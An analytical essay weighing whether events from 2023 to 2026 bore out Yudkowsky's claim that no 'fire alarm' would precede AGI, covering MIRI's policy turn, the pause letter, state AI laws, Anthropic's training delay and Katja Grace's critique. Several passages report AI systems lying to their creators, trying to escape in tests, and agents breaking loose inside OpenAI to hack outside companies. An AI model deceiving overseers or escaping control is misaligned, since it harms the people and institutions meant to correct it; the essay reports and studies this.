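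His story about the Senate is more telling. Bourgon took part in one of its AI Insight Forums, where senators of both parties heard from invited guests. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened the meeting by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI leading to a doomsday scenario, while senators and their staff took notes. Bourgon wrote that MIRI "would not have predicted this level of interest" at the beginning of the year. "P(doom)" had been half-joking slang among people who worry about AI. Once the majority leader uses it to open a Senate meeting, a guest can give a high number without much fear of looking foolish. This is good evidence against the permission claim as it applies to talking.

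MIRI concluded that the situation still looked bleak, but "a little less bleak" than a year earlier, because of how public conversation had shifted. MIRI now thought it more likely that governments could pass meaningful rules to prevent the development of unaligned AI smarter than people, but it still expected that public opinion would have to shift further before the world changed course enough. It chose policy work, which seemed "very unlikely to save us", because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

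The institute put policy and communication ahead of the technical research that had occupied it for years, which suggests that the change of mind was sincere. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the shift both to increasing pessimism about anyone solving alignment in time and to the institute having become "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about an international agreement to halt frontier AI. Pessimism about research could have led MIRI to policy even if its opinion of governments had not improved, so the shift is weaker evidence of optimism than it may appear.

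Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the move in a footnote to the update. She argued that the institute should keep a substantial focus on research, particularly research that could support safety standards. She expected more to come from influencing decision makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

Another footnote complicates the defence that people could talk openly of AGI in ten years because the end was already very near. In autumn 2023 most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when they expected AGI, using a definition from Metaculus. Their median answer was nine years and their mean was 14.6, with one researcher answering 52. If the median was right, people who said "ten years" in 2023 were nearly correct, but they were able to say it about nine years before AGI. MIRI also thought it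 a very live possibility that AGI was only a few years away, which would make the defence stronger.

### The public, governments and the essay

MIRI and Yudkowsky both conceded that they had misjudged how the public would react, but not that the 2017 essay had been wrong. Their mistake damages the essay only indirectly. Yudkowsky had argued there that people hide their worry from one another, which did not require them to be indifferent when someone explained the danger to them directly. He misjudged how many people would support a halt, but he had not tried to forecast that in the essay.

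MIRI's admission about governments was weaker. Before 2023, the difficulties of an international halt had seemed so obvious to the institute that it placed much more hope in alignment research. Afterwards it thought a halt somewhat less unlikely. Bourgon had seen senators listen, but he didn't claim that any government had handled the danger well, and the response claim is about what institutions do after they have listened.

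He even planned for the possibility that the senators would not act yet. If governments were unwilling to impose a moratorium, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field later. He thought this might be useful if policymakers became more alarmed, for instance after a major AI disaster that humanity survived. Someone who had entirely rejected the response claim would not need such a plan, but neither would someone who held the claim in its strictest form, since on that view the next disaster would not make governments any wiser.

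Yudkowsky has made no known public comment since 2023 on whether the forecast in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* held up, though he posts so much on X that a remark there could easily have gone unnoticed. What he and his colleagues have since written about alarms and warnings mostly agrees with the essay.

MIRI's communications strategy of May 2024 is an early example. MIRI wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it. The sweeping legislation it wanted did not seem close, and it feared that ordinary politics would turn most bills into ineffective compromises. It said it was not building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, partly because other groups were better at this. MIRI also thought, in an argument very close to the agreed-sign claim, that the most worrying abilities could not really be shown in a demonstration, and that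 "by the time they can, it will be too late."

The strategy also describes pluralistic ignorance, without using the term. According to MIRI, many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but gave a watered-down version in public. It thought many people who knew about the risk had largely kept silent over the years or spoken only to other insiders, and it asked them to try talking to their friends and families. A year after Hinton left Google, MIRI evidently still thought some people who knew most about the danger were embarrassed to speak or thought it unwise.

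### Raising an alarm by hand

By the middle of 2025, Soares had come to think that people worried about AI were partly causing the embarrassment they feared. Soares (2025) argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners readily pick up social cues, so anyone who brings up extinction as though it were shameful invites them to treat it that way. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest warning was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that a self-improving AI could wipe out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

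Soares chose this story because it suited his argument, and he was not free to give the details. The responses to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are somewhat better evidence, since he also reported who had turned him down. He thought that he and Yudkowsky had approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time, which was much better than he had expected. But most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would yet endorse it publicly. Soares concluded that society was ready for the conversation but was not yet having it.

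The permission claim would predict this gap between private and public opinion, which still existed two years after the extinction statement. But the gap does not prove embarrassment. The book calls for a worldwide halt to the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses all of humanity at every kind of thinking, and a politician could share the fear expressed in the book without wanting to endorse a halt publicly.

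In *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares collected public statements by American politicians of both parties from the summer of 2025. One politician had called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Yudkowsky and Soares thought that the world was beginning to take notice, but that much more progress was needed.

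The twelfth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist". According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 12*, it discusses how scientists, engineers and policymakers were talking about the problem, or failing to. In an interview published just before the book came out, Yudkowsky observed that people "have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist" (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). He thought someone simply had to say what was happening and then see how the world responded. So in 2025 he still regarded the fear of seeming frightened as an obstacle, and he still thought the remedy was for someone to speak up anyway.

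Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares thought the response had been adequate. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares wrote that humanity was "simply not responding appropriately to the challenge before us". He thought there had been no proper national or international conversation about superintelligence, which could make the issue look more niche and controversial than it was. His friends in policy had spent years warning officials about lesser dangers, such as terrorists using ChatGPT to make bioweapons, and as far as he could tell this had achieved nothing that would prevent superintelligence. But he reported that many of his own frank conversations in Washington had been encouraging, and according to a late addition to the page, plain speaking seemed to be increasingly effective.

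On the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares were harsher about the response to AI misbehaviour. Around 2010, they recalled, people sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if anyone was lucky enough to catch an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. AIs had since done both in tests, and humanity had responded with, more or less, "a collective shrug". They thought this was partly because the AIs had tried to escape only a small fraction of the time, in contrived laboratory scenarios, and might have been playing a role. They also thought that developers had reasons to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves, so experts would never agree on what any single observation meant. Each new attempt would be a little more competent than the last and so would seem like old news.

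This restates the claim about an agreed sign with new examples, but it is less categorical in one respect than Yudkowsky was in 2017. It says only that "there isn't necessarily going to be a clear alarm later", and it lists some things that might turn opinion: a minor disaster, an invention that made AIs take the initiative in a way that frightened people, or a cascade of reactions set off by the book itself.

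Yudkowsky and Soares also suggested how a badly understood shock might still lead to a ban. They pointed out that American officials who already wanted to topple the government of Iraq used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as their excuse, although Iraq was largely unrelated to them. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a small AI disaster in the same way. This could happen without general agreement about what the disaster meant and without a government suddenly becoming wise, so it is compatible with both the agreed-sign claim and the response claim. This is the closest Yudkowsky is known to have come to revising the essay, though he and Soares were mostly discussing disasters rather than signs that AGI was near.

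They said they had written the book "to raise an alarm", but a book is more like one student standing up and shouting about the smoke than like a fire alarm. They worried that readers would treat the book as another reason to wait for a later alarm, or to leave the problem to other people who had now heard the warning.

A year later, the excuse that such behaviour occurred only in laboratory tests had largely gone. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, wrote that AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, quickly reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. They complained that OpenAI waited until the end of July to come "kinda-sorta clean", and that people learned only in August how much worse the episode was than the first announcements had implied.

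The book had meanwhile become a bestseller, praised by people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. In January 2026, about six months after Soares complained that no member of Congress would endorse it publicly, Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress. Yudkowsky and Soares marked the anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies for readers to pass on, because "we need all hands on deck".

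## Why did others say that talk without coordinated action confirmed the essay?

Those who think that 2023 supported Yudkowsky can accept almost everything that Barnett and others said about the talk. A fire alarm is meant to get people out of a building, they argue, but the talk in 2023 led to no comparable action. People could say on television that AI might kill everyone, yet no leading company or government halted the training of more powerful systems. On this view, the talk was not an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, and the institutions that had ignored the danger before still failed to deal with it.

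This verdict is partly a reconstruction, because nobody seems to have set out the whole argument as a judgment on the 2017 essay, though people have made parts of it. Ben Pace had Yudkowsky in mind when he told LessWrong readers that the analogy refers to an alarm's effect, but he was discussing one set of forecasts rather than 2023. On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares complained of a "collective shrug" at AIs that lied to their makers, but they didn't mention the essay. Two forum posts from 2026 describe a society that still has not responded, and they don't mention the essay either.

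### Does an alarm have to empty the building?

Yudkowsky's wording supports the first step, because in the permission claim he pairs talking about AGI with leaving the building. Grace (2021) likewise described people waiting for an alarm so that they could "respond then without shame". Talk alone would not be enough on either reading.

But this inference is a little too strong. Yudkowsky wrote that people who hear an alarm learn that it is socially acceptable to react. He did not say that they must all leave. If the doors are locked, people will stay inside even though the alarm has worked and they know nobody will laugh at them for leaving. The lack of coordinated action in 2023 therefore shows that there was no alarm only if embarrassment was what kept people from acting.

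An alarm also has to reach everyone, and the supporters of the verdict have a stronger case on this point. In an EA Forum discussion of the Metaculus forecasts that Leong had shared, one user wrote that the alarm had first rung inside DeepMind in 2017, or perhaps inside OpenAI in 2020, that it was now going off all over Microsoft, and that to some people it was "already deafening". Another user predicted no AGI within ten years and an AI bubble like the dot-com boom. Even within one discussion, then, the signal had not reached everyone the way a loud fire alarm would.

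Three years later, a software engineer was still looking for a moment that everyone would recognise. *Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026) announced the engineer's personal decision to start treating AI as an emergency, a step the engineer had first considered more than three years before, so probably by the middle of 2023. Several developments had settled the matter: the engineer was no longer supposed to write any code by hand at work, a company had held back a model because of its dangerous abilities, and another model had broken out of its test environment and hacked an outside organisation. The engineer planned to quadruple some modest donations and perhaps start a local group to campaign for a pause.

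The engineer wrote the post partly because there would probably never be a good "Schelling point" for pulling the alarm, a moment that people converge on without arranging it. Announcing the decision might get others to join in, and if it was too early, readers could say so. Yudkowsky had predicted roughly this state of mind, in which the signs pile up and people still feel nervous that they are worrying too soon, though this is only one person's account. A fire alarm would not have helped someone in the replies who, when told to take a course in AI safety, doubted being qualified for any of the jobs it might lead to.

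### Two requests, and what became of them

No leading laboratory announced the six-month halt that the pause letter's signatories had asked for, and no government imposed one. The six months ran out in September 2023.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in May and went on building, while investors put more and more money into the industry. In December, Google announced Gemini, a model built by Google DeepMind, and reported that its largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests. The pause letter's signatories had wanted nobody to train such a system yet. Demis Hassabis, who ran the laboratory, broke no promise, because the extinction statement did not commit anyone to stopping. But his case shows how little the talk had come to mean, since the head of a leading laboratory could publicly rank his own field with nuclear war and release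 a stronger model seven months later.

The fate of the pause letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because many signatories had not expected a pause. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper written that spring for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke personally with 21 signatories. People without time for an interview could fill in an online form. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

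Almost none of them had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Several thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step, and many did not share the fears of an apocalypse expressed in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory had not read the whole letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe anybody who signed it would expect a pause. But they all agreed that companies were developing AI too fast. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and their own worries included misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

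Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged the limits of their interviews. About a quarter of the people they emailed contributed, MIT was heavily over-represented, and signatories with reservations had more reason than most to explain them. Nobody can use these interviews to estimate how many of the letter's signatories feared extinction, but they do show that some early and respected signatories meant something quite different from what the letter said.

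In the smoke-filled room, each student looked calmer than he felt, so the others underestimated how worried he was. The signatories gave roughly the opposite impression, because they looked more united than they were. A newspaper reader who saw more than a thousand names could easily conclude that more than a thousand experts feared losing control of AI and wanted a halt. It was common knowledge that the experts had signed, since everyone knew it and knew that everyone else did, but nobody could tell from the list what the experts believed, let alone when they expected AGI.

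The same doubt hardly applies to the extinction statement, because it is one sentence long and a signatory could not have disagreed with almost every line of it. Goudarzi counted more than 350 signatories by the end of May, and the public could fairly assume that they thought AI might cause human extinction. So 2023 produced some common knowledge about danger, although the supporters of the confirmation verdict are right that it produced none about timing.

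One of the interviews, with Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, also counts against them. He told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". He admitted that nobody could know whether the companies would otherwise have gone faster, but he thought they had slowed down. A fire alarm gives people this same cover for being cautious. Perilli doubted that it would be enough. He asked whether people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would let a group of researchers or ethicists get in the way.

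### What could have refuted the essay?

Anyone who says 2023 confirmed the essay should be able to describe a 2023 that would have proved Yudkowsky wrong, because a forecast that fits every possible outcome is useless. People talked but took no coordinated action, which supposedly confirms the essay, but silence would have confirmed it too. If governments had passed bad laws, a defender could have cited the law of continued failure, and if the laws had been good, the defender could have said that the end must be very near, since Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant by then.

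This objection is a serious one against how people can use the essay, but it is less fair to what Yudkowsky wrote. He said clearly enough what kind of sign he was ruling out, and such a sign is easy to imagine. It is harder to say in advance how closely an event must match that description to count.

The forum post *AI fire alarm scenarios* tries to define an alarm, roughly as something that leaves 90% of AI researchers sounding more worried. The writer then gave a probability for each of several ways in which people might notice, or fail to notice, that AI was transforming the world, but declined to defend the numbers. The estimates included a 15% chance of an alarm not on the list, and a 25% chance that there would be neither an alarm nor an interesting story about what had prevented one. A survey could check whether the 90% threshold had been met, but it would measure only worry. Nine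 in ten researchers could sound more worried and still be afraid or unwilling to act, so meeting the threshold would not settle the argument about 2023.

A better reply to the charge is that the permission claim and the response claim fail under different conditions. The permission claim would fail if, some time before AGI, people could make sacrifices because they thought AGI was near, and their colleagues, investors or voters generally found this reasonable. How others treat the people who make these sacrifices matters more than how many people make them. If a company head paused a training run and rivals laughed, that would support Yudkowsky, but if the rivals disagreed without thinking less of that person, it would count against him. A single case would not be enough, because he was writing about what everyone can see that everyone accepts.

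The response claim would be refuted if an institution that had ignored earlier signs responded to a later one in time and in proportion to the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares use aviation as an example of a competent response. The US Federal Aviation Administration has every plane crash investigated in hundreds of pages of detail, and it keeps fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. When an AI misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares say, its developers retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

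One of these conditions can be met without the other. Everyone might feel free to act on the danger while governments pass useless laws, which would make the permission claim false and the response claim true. Or a few capable officials might quietly impose strict limits while most people still found the subject embarrassing, which would make the permission claim true and the response claim false. So 2023 could have refuted Yudkowsky. It would have done so if, for example, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to the six-month pause in April, newspapers had called them sensible, and governments that had never considered AGI had used the time to draw up effective rules.

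Some historical events also look like exceptions to the law of continued failure, which shows that events could contradict it. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, gives the example of Sputnik. After the Second World War, the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed a National Science Foundation with an initial budget of $33.5 million, but the foundation got only $3.5 million in its first full year. Americans knew vaguely about the Soviet atom bomb, hydrogen bomb and missile tests, but remained complacent. Then the Soviet Union put the satellite into orbit in October 1957. Within a year Congress had passed a law that put billions into education, and by 1959 the foundation's budget had tripled from its level before the launch.

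A defender could answer that American science was mostly working already, so it falls under Yudkowsky's exception for systems that fail in only a step or two. That may be true, but if every country that recovers from a failure turns out afterwards to have been mostly competent, the law really is empty. Applying it to AI requires deciding beforehand whether today's governments and companies are nearly competent or hopelessly far from it. Yudkowsky did so in 2017, when he put the authorities who talked about AGI firmly among the hopeless cases.

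The events of 2023 could not have strongly confirmed the essay, even if they could have refuted it. Yudkowsky forecast that no alarm would ring before AGI, but someone who expects an alarm eventually would also expect most years to pass without one. Suppose this person had given a shock like ChatGPT a 20% chance of producing both open talk and real action. The absence of action has a probability of 1 under Yudkowsky's forecast and 0.8 under the rival forecast, so it shifts the odds towards Yudkowsky's by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. If the person had put the chance at 80%, the factor would be 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. The inaction of 2023 therefore counts against people who were confident that a talking machine would jolt the world into stopping, but it is weak evidence about whether a bigger shock might.

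The inaction also creates a problem for Yudkowsky's explanation. He wrote that the reluctance to act is "the reluctance to be seen looking foolish". By the summer of 2023, people could speak about extinction with much less of that fear. If it had been the main obstacle, its decline should have led to much more action, so people's failure to stop needs some other explanation. On this view, Yudkowsky correctly predicted that people would not act but was partly wrong about why.

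### Other reasons for staying in the room

Some people heard the warning and did not believe it. The day after the extinction statement appeared, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They thought that a technology's greatest dangers usually come from the people who control it and use it to gain wealth and power, and that focusing on rogue AI could make those dangers worse. They were wary of anyone who hoped to profit from bringing people fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". In their view, the industry leaders who had signed the statement were best placed to gain wealth and power from AI, and the regulations those leaders wanted would entrench them.

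Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, was gentler. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers the following week, he wrote that he respected scientists who had signed the statement but still didn't understand their concern, and that he wanted a conversation about realistic risks.

None of these people sound afraid of looking foolish. They have looked at the signs of danger and decided that they are harmless, or that the person warning about them stands to profit. Their inaction is no evidence for the permission claim, but it does support the agreed-sign claim, because Yudkowsky had predicted that experts would keep disagreeing about what they saw. Ng's reply is the stronger evidence of the two, because he trusted the scientists and had heard their warning, but was not persuaded by their names.

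Competition better explains why some people believed the warning and carried on. Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist who had spent a year at OpenAI, told Struckman and Kupiec that "this is all happening because of competition". Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought the companies had no interest in destroying the world but were unlikely to pause, partly because none of them trusted the others to do the same.

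The fire analogy fails here because a student who walks out of a burning room is safe whatever the other students do, but a laboratory that stops alone is not. It falls behind its rivals, and if one of them builds an AGI that kills everyone, the people who stopped will die too. Common knowledge that there is a fire would get the students out, but the laboratories would also need some way to check that the others had stopped.

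Yudkowsky could reply that for most of the essay he was asking people to start alignment research, which anyone can do without waiting for a competitor. That is fair, so the competition objection applies only if "exit the building" means a shutdown. But the verdict that 2023 confirmed the essay also depends on that meaning. If leaving meant doing research, then the governments that set up safety institutes in 2023 had at least begun to leave, and talk had led to some action.

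Competition and embarrassment may also be harder to separate than they look. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the company heads were desperate because they were a few years away from building something that scared them. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he thought they wanted something to step in and defuse the race but generally did not believe anything could. He called this a mistake, since governments could intervene through the supply of computer chips. If Krueger is right, each company keeps racing partly because the others are racing and seem to think the race is inevitable, much as the students stayed in their seats because the other students did. An event that showed every company that the rest wanted to stop would still be useful, but the companies would also need a way to enforce an agreement to stop.

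Employees behaved as though competition was the main obstacle. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at the leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter about the pace of development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that they asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" it. Their willingness to sign suggests that they were not ashamed of their fears, and their appeal to the government suggests that they could not solve the problem by stopping on their own. That September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said publicly that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and that his company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. The subject was evidently no longer embarrassing, even for someone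 whose employer was building the technology.

*Warning shots* lists further causes, which do not include fear of looking foolish. Its writer thought political groups now saw reality so differently that no event would mean the same thing to all of them. Progress had also become too fast to see, just as a car at 400 miles per hour looks the same from the trackside as one at 150. And people worried about too many different things. At a protest in London in early 2026, their concerns ranged from the end of humanity to the future of human creativity. The writer concluded that we are behaving like a society that has not yet had its warning shot. Someone could quote that in support of Yudkowsky, but if these are the real causes, making alarm respectable would not have removed them.

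### Laws, and a delay of six weeks

The three years after 2023 tested the response claim further. Yudkowsky and Soares had a reason to expect the response to get worse. In *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on their book's website, they argued that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm about AI too early, and others rightly dismiss it as overblown. The same alarm is then hard to raise again, even when the technology has advanced enough to justify it, because society has learned not to take it seriously. They named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient.

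Some American states, by contrast, have passed laws. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, but a law on the most advanced AI systems has been in force there since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

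These laws refute the response claim if it is taken to mean that governments would do nothing. Whether they are a competent response depends on how large and how close the danger is. They mostly require companies to disclose their plans and let others inspect them, and do little to limit what a company may train. The penalty for a first violation in New York is at most $1 million, which is no more than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. The laws are a sensible start that legislators can build on if dangerous AI is twenty years off, but if it is three years off, audits that begin in 2028 are nearly useless, and the law of continued failure looks sound. Isola foresaw something like this in 2023, when he was optimistic about how quickly the US government was moving and said, "They'll probably mess it up, but it's better than ignoring it."

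Anthropic then delayed training its next model, a step no leading company had taken in 2023. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the model, would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had already called in September for an industry-wide slowdown. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will now wait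 14 days before using a new model to help improve the next ones.

The delay is the best evidence so far against the part of the permission claim about acting. Amodei gave up time in a race and said publicly that he did so for safety. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay, so he was not waiting for a sign that everyone accepted. On LessWrong, where many readers distrust AI companies, the most popular reply to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also taking several other costly steps. But Anthropic has always presented itself as the cautious company, so it can probably delay with less embarrassment than its rivals could.

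For the same reason, the delay is a poor test of the response claim. Yudkowsky's law is about institutions that ignored the earlier signs. He expected that anyone able to react well to a later sign had probably already started thinking about the problem. Amodei had been writing about AI safety since before the 2017 essay. A similar delay at a company whose leaders had spent years dismissing the danger would be much stronger evidence against the law.

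Anthropic was also alone in delaying its training. In the passage that StanislavKrym quoted, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay set Anthropic itself back at least 42 days. If its rivals had stopped for the same six weeks, dangerous capabilities would presumably have been postponed by much closer to 42 days.

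## Was a single alarm the right thing to look for?

People who think an alarm rang in 2023 and people who think none did both assume that groups respond to danger because of an alarm. Katja Grace disputed this in "Beyond fire alarms" (2021), more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. She strongly agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay and took no position on whether an alarm for AGI would ever come. She thought it hardly mattered, because people seldom escape danger by responding to an alarm, even in fires.

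### How well do fire alarms work?

Grace's first point was that people often ignore alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang while the smoke came in. The person sitting alone jumped up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, and many grew more nervous. They left quickly once a person in a vest told them to go. Grace also collected tweets about people ignoring alarms in an airport, a hospital and a meeting with representatives of the town fire marshal.

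Grace's most serious example was the 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester, which killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. According to an evacuation expert, some customers who had paid for their meals thought they had time to finish them, even though they could see the smoke and hear the alarms. Grace acknowledged that the alarm might have come too late.

This is fairly weak evidence. The professor in the first film told her that the participants were real but that his team had never written up the experiment. People who obey an alarm rarely tweet about it, and, as one of her readers pointed out, some of the alarms in the tweets were probably drills. The examples show that an alarm can fail to get a group to act, but not how often this happens.

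They are still a problem for Yudkowsky's explanation, because common knowledge is fragile. If people know that others sometimes sit through alarms, nobody who hears one can be sure that everyone else will find it reasonable to leave. But people may not need to be sure. If an alarm makes it very likely that others will understand, that could be enough to get most people to leave.

Grace thought that fire alarms work in several ways. She guessed that much of their value lies in alerting people who are asleep or have seen no sign of a fire, though she was a little puzzled because she remembered reading that most people who die in fires are awake. In schools and student housing, people also leave because they would get into trouble if they stayed. Another reason to leave is that the noise is unbearable. She once fled an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that she hardly worried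 about fire by the end, but she still remembered the sound with horror.

An alarm also gives a cautious person something to point to. Someone who gets up because of a faint smell is relying on their own senses, and their friends may think them foolish, but anyone can hear an alarm. She thought alarms reduce embarrassment more in this way than by creating common knowledge, and that they can do so to varying degrees. In the case of AI, she thought it was easier to say "have you seen GPT-3 though?" than to say that AI seems scary. By that standard the extinction statement was an excellent alarm, because a worried civil servant could cite it instead of a hunch, even if it didn't persuade everybody at once.

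### Smelling smoke together

Grace thought people usually respond to risks through "the normal dance of accumulating evidence and escalating discussion". For example, one person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another sniffs and wonders if it is smoke, and someone frowns and goes to look. They each adjust to what the others say until the group is either worried or reassured. People who fear embarrassment disguise their concern as a joke and drop it if others laugh, which slows this process but does not stop it.

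She gave two examples from her own life. At about three one morning, her boyfriend asked whether she could smell smoke. She could, and had already checked the house and found people on Twitter who smelled it too. The fire was far away, probably in Napa or Sonoma. Another time, she was standing in a square in a foreign city with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. They joked about it and changed the subject, but she stayed worried and discreetly looked for news on her phone. She suspected that the jokes could have led to real concern if anyone had followed up on them.

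In a large crowd, one person leaving makes it easier for the next to leave, and the people outside may begin to support one another and look down on those still in the building. Grace thought that by the time someone is publicly urging others to act on a risk, there may already be a group outside to join. A newcomer might then worry less about looking frightened than about looking like a member of that group.

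She looked for alarms in the history of other risks and found hardly any. A few people were already worried about the ozone layer and investigating it when the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976 that the evidence strongly supported them. Several national bans on the chemicals involved seem to have followed. A few people's worries about some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, grew into the Asilomar conference, though other scientists opposed them until the end. She knew of no single event that had made people care about climate change. Hiroshima might have been an alarm for nuclear weapons, but it was unclear what responding to it would have meant. If it meant surrender, Japan had not surrendered by the time the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

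Grace did not research these cases deeply. She relied partly on a quick look at Wikipedia and admitted that she was bad at thinking of examples. Sputnik looks more like an alarm than anything on her list. But with the ozone bans and the Asilomar conference, people did take precautions against dangers that many others still doubted.

Grace also disagreed with Yudkowsky about what to do. He told readers to act now because no alarm would come. She thought that people whose best guess was that they should do nothing about AGI should not act merely because there would be no alarm. They should keep reading the signs and correct for everyone's tendency to look calm. Their advice is closer than it sounds, since Yudkowsky's test of imagining that everyone else already agrees with you is one way to make that correction. They disagreed more about the future. Grace took him to mean that things would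 look much the same until AGI, whereas she expected the evidence and the discussion to keep developing. She allowed that she might have misread him, and he did grant that the signs could become blatant near the end.

### Other ways out of the room

Grace came to doubt that shame about fear was the main problem even in the smoke-filled room. The students who stayed told the psychologists they had decided there was no fire. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two students from different groups thought it was a gas meant to make them answer truthfully. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people who heard someone having a seizure in another room were less likely to help if they thought four others could hear it too. They had no need to look calm, because the others could not see them.

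The seizure experiment is weaker support for Yudkowsky's explanation than it looks, because each person may have held back expecting someone else to help. Latané and Nida's review of bystander experiments fits his explanation better.

Her better argument is a long list of things that have nothing to do with fear but are hard to do in front of others. She would find it hard to leave a room of people filling in questionnaires even if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. She also lists correcting a professor's equation and wearing a cape. She therefore used a friend's word, "groupstruck", for anyone hampered in any way by other people's attention.

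People may stay seated when there might be a fire because standing up looks like a bid for others to follow, and so like a claim to status. If so, it should help to announce that one is leaving only because one is unreasonably cautious, but if people are instead afraid of looking frightened, the same announcement should make things worse. Grace's intuition was that it would help. The writer who called Bing's chatbot a fire alarm did something similar by declaring that they had no status to lose.

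She listed sixteen remedies, and building an alarm was the last. Someone can go first and accept the embarrassment. Worried people can talk in small groups. If five hundred people in an auditorium were instead split into a hundred rooms of five, some groups would probably leave and others might see them go. A dean can write evacuation rules long before any fire, when caution does not look like fear. An AI company could appoint something like a fire warden, with the authority to tell colleagues to stop working on a project.

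People make fire alarms, and Grace thought that anyone who regretted the lack of one for AI should consider making it. They would have to choose measurable milestones before anyone had a social reason to play them down, get authorities to agree on the precautions each milestone would trigger, and publish how close AI was to reaching them. She did not expect a new invention to serve as an alarm by itself, because developments nearly always worry some people and not others. She thought the news that Stephen Hawking considered AI a problem was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was.

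### The objection from Covid-19 and Chernobyl

A reader on LessWrong made the most serious objection. The reader accepted that most real risks have no fire alarm, but thought this was "quite bad" because it leaves people no way to create common knowledge. Yudkowsky would presumably agree that natural alarms are rare. Grace needed evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster rather than after it, and the reader found that evidence "remarkably slim". The reader asked how, on her account, Covid-19 had become so bad, how the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters had happened, and why global warming was continuing. Grace answered other readers' questions about the experiments, but she is not known to have answered these.

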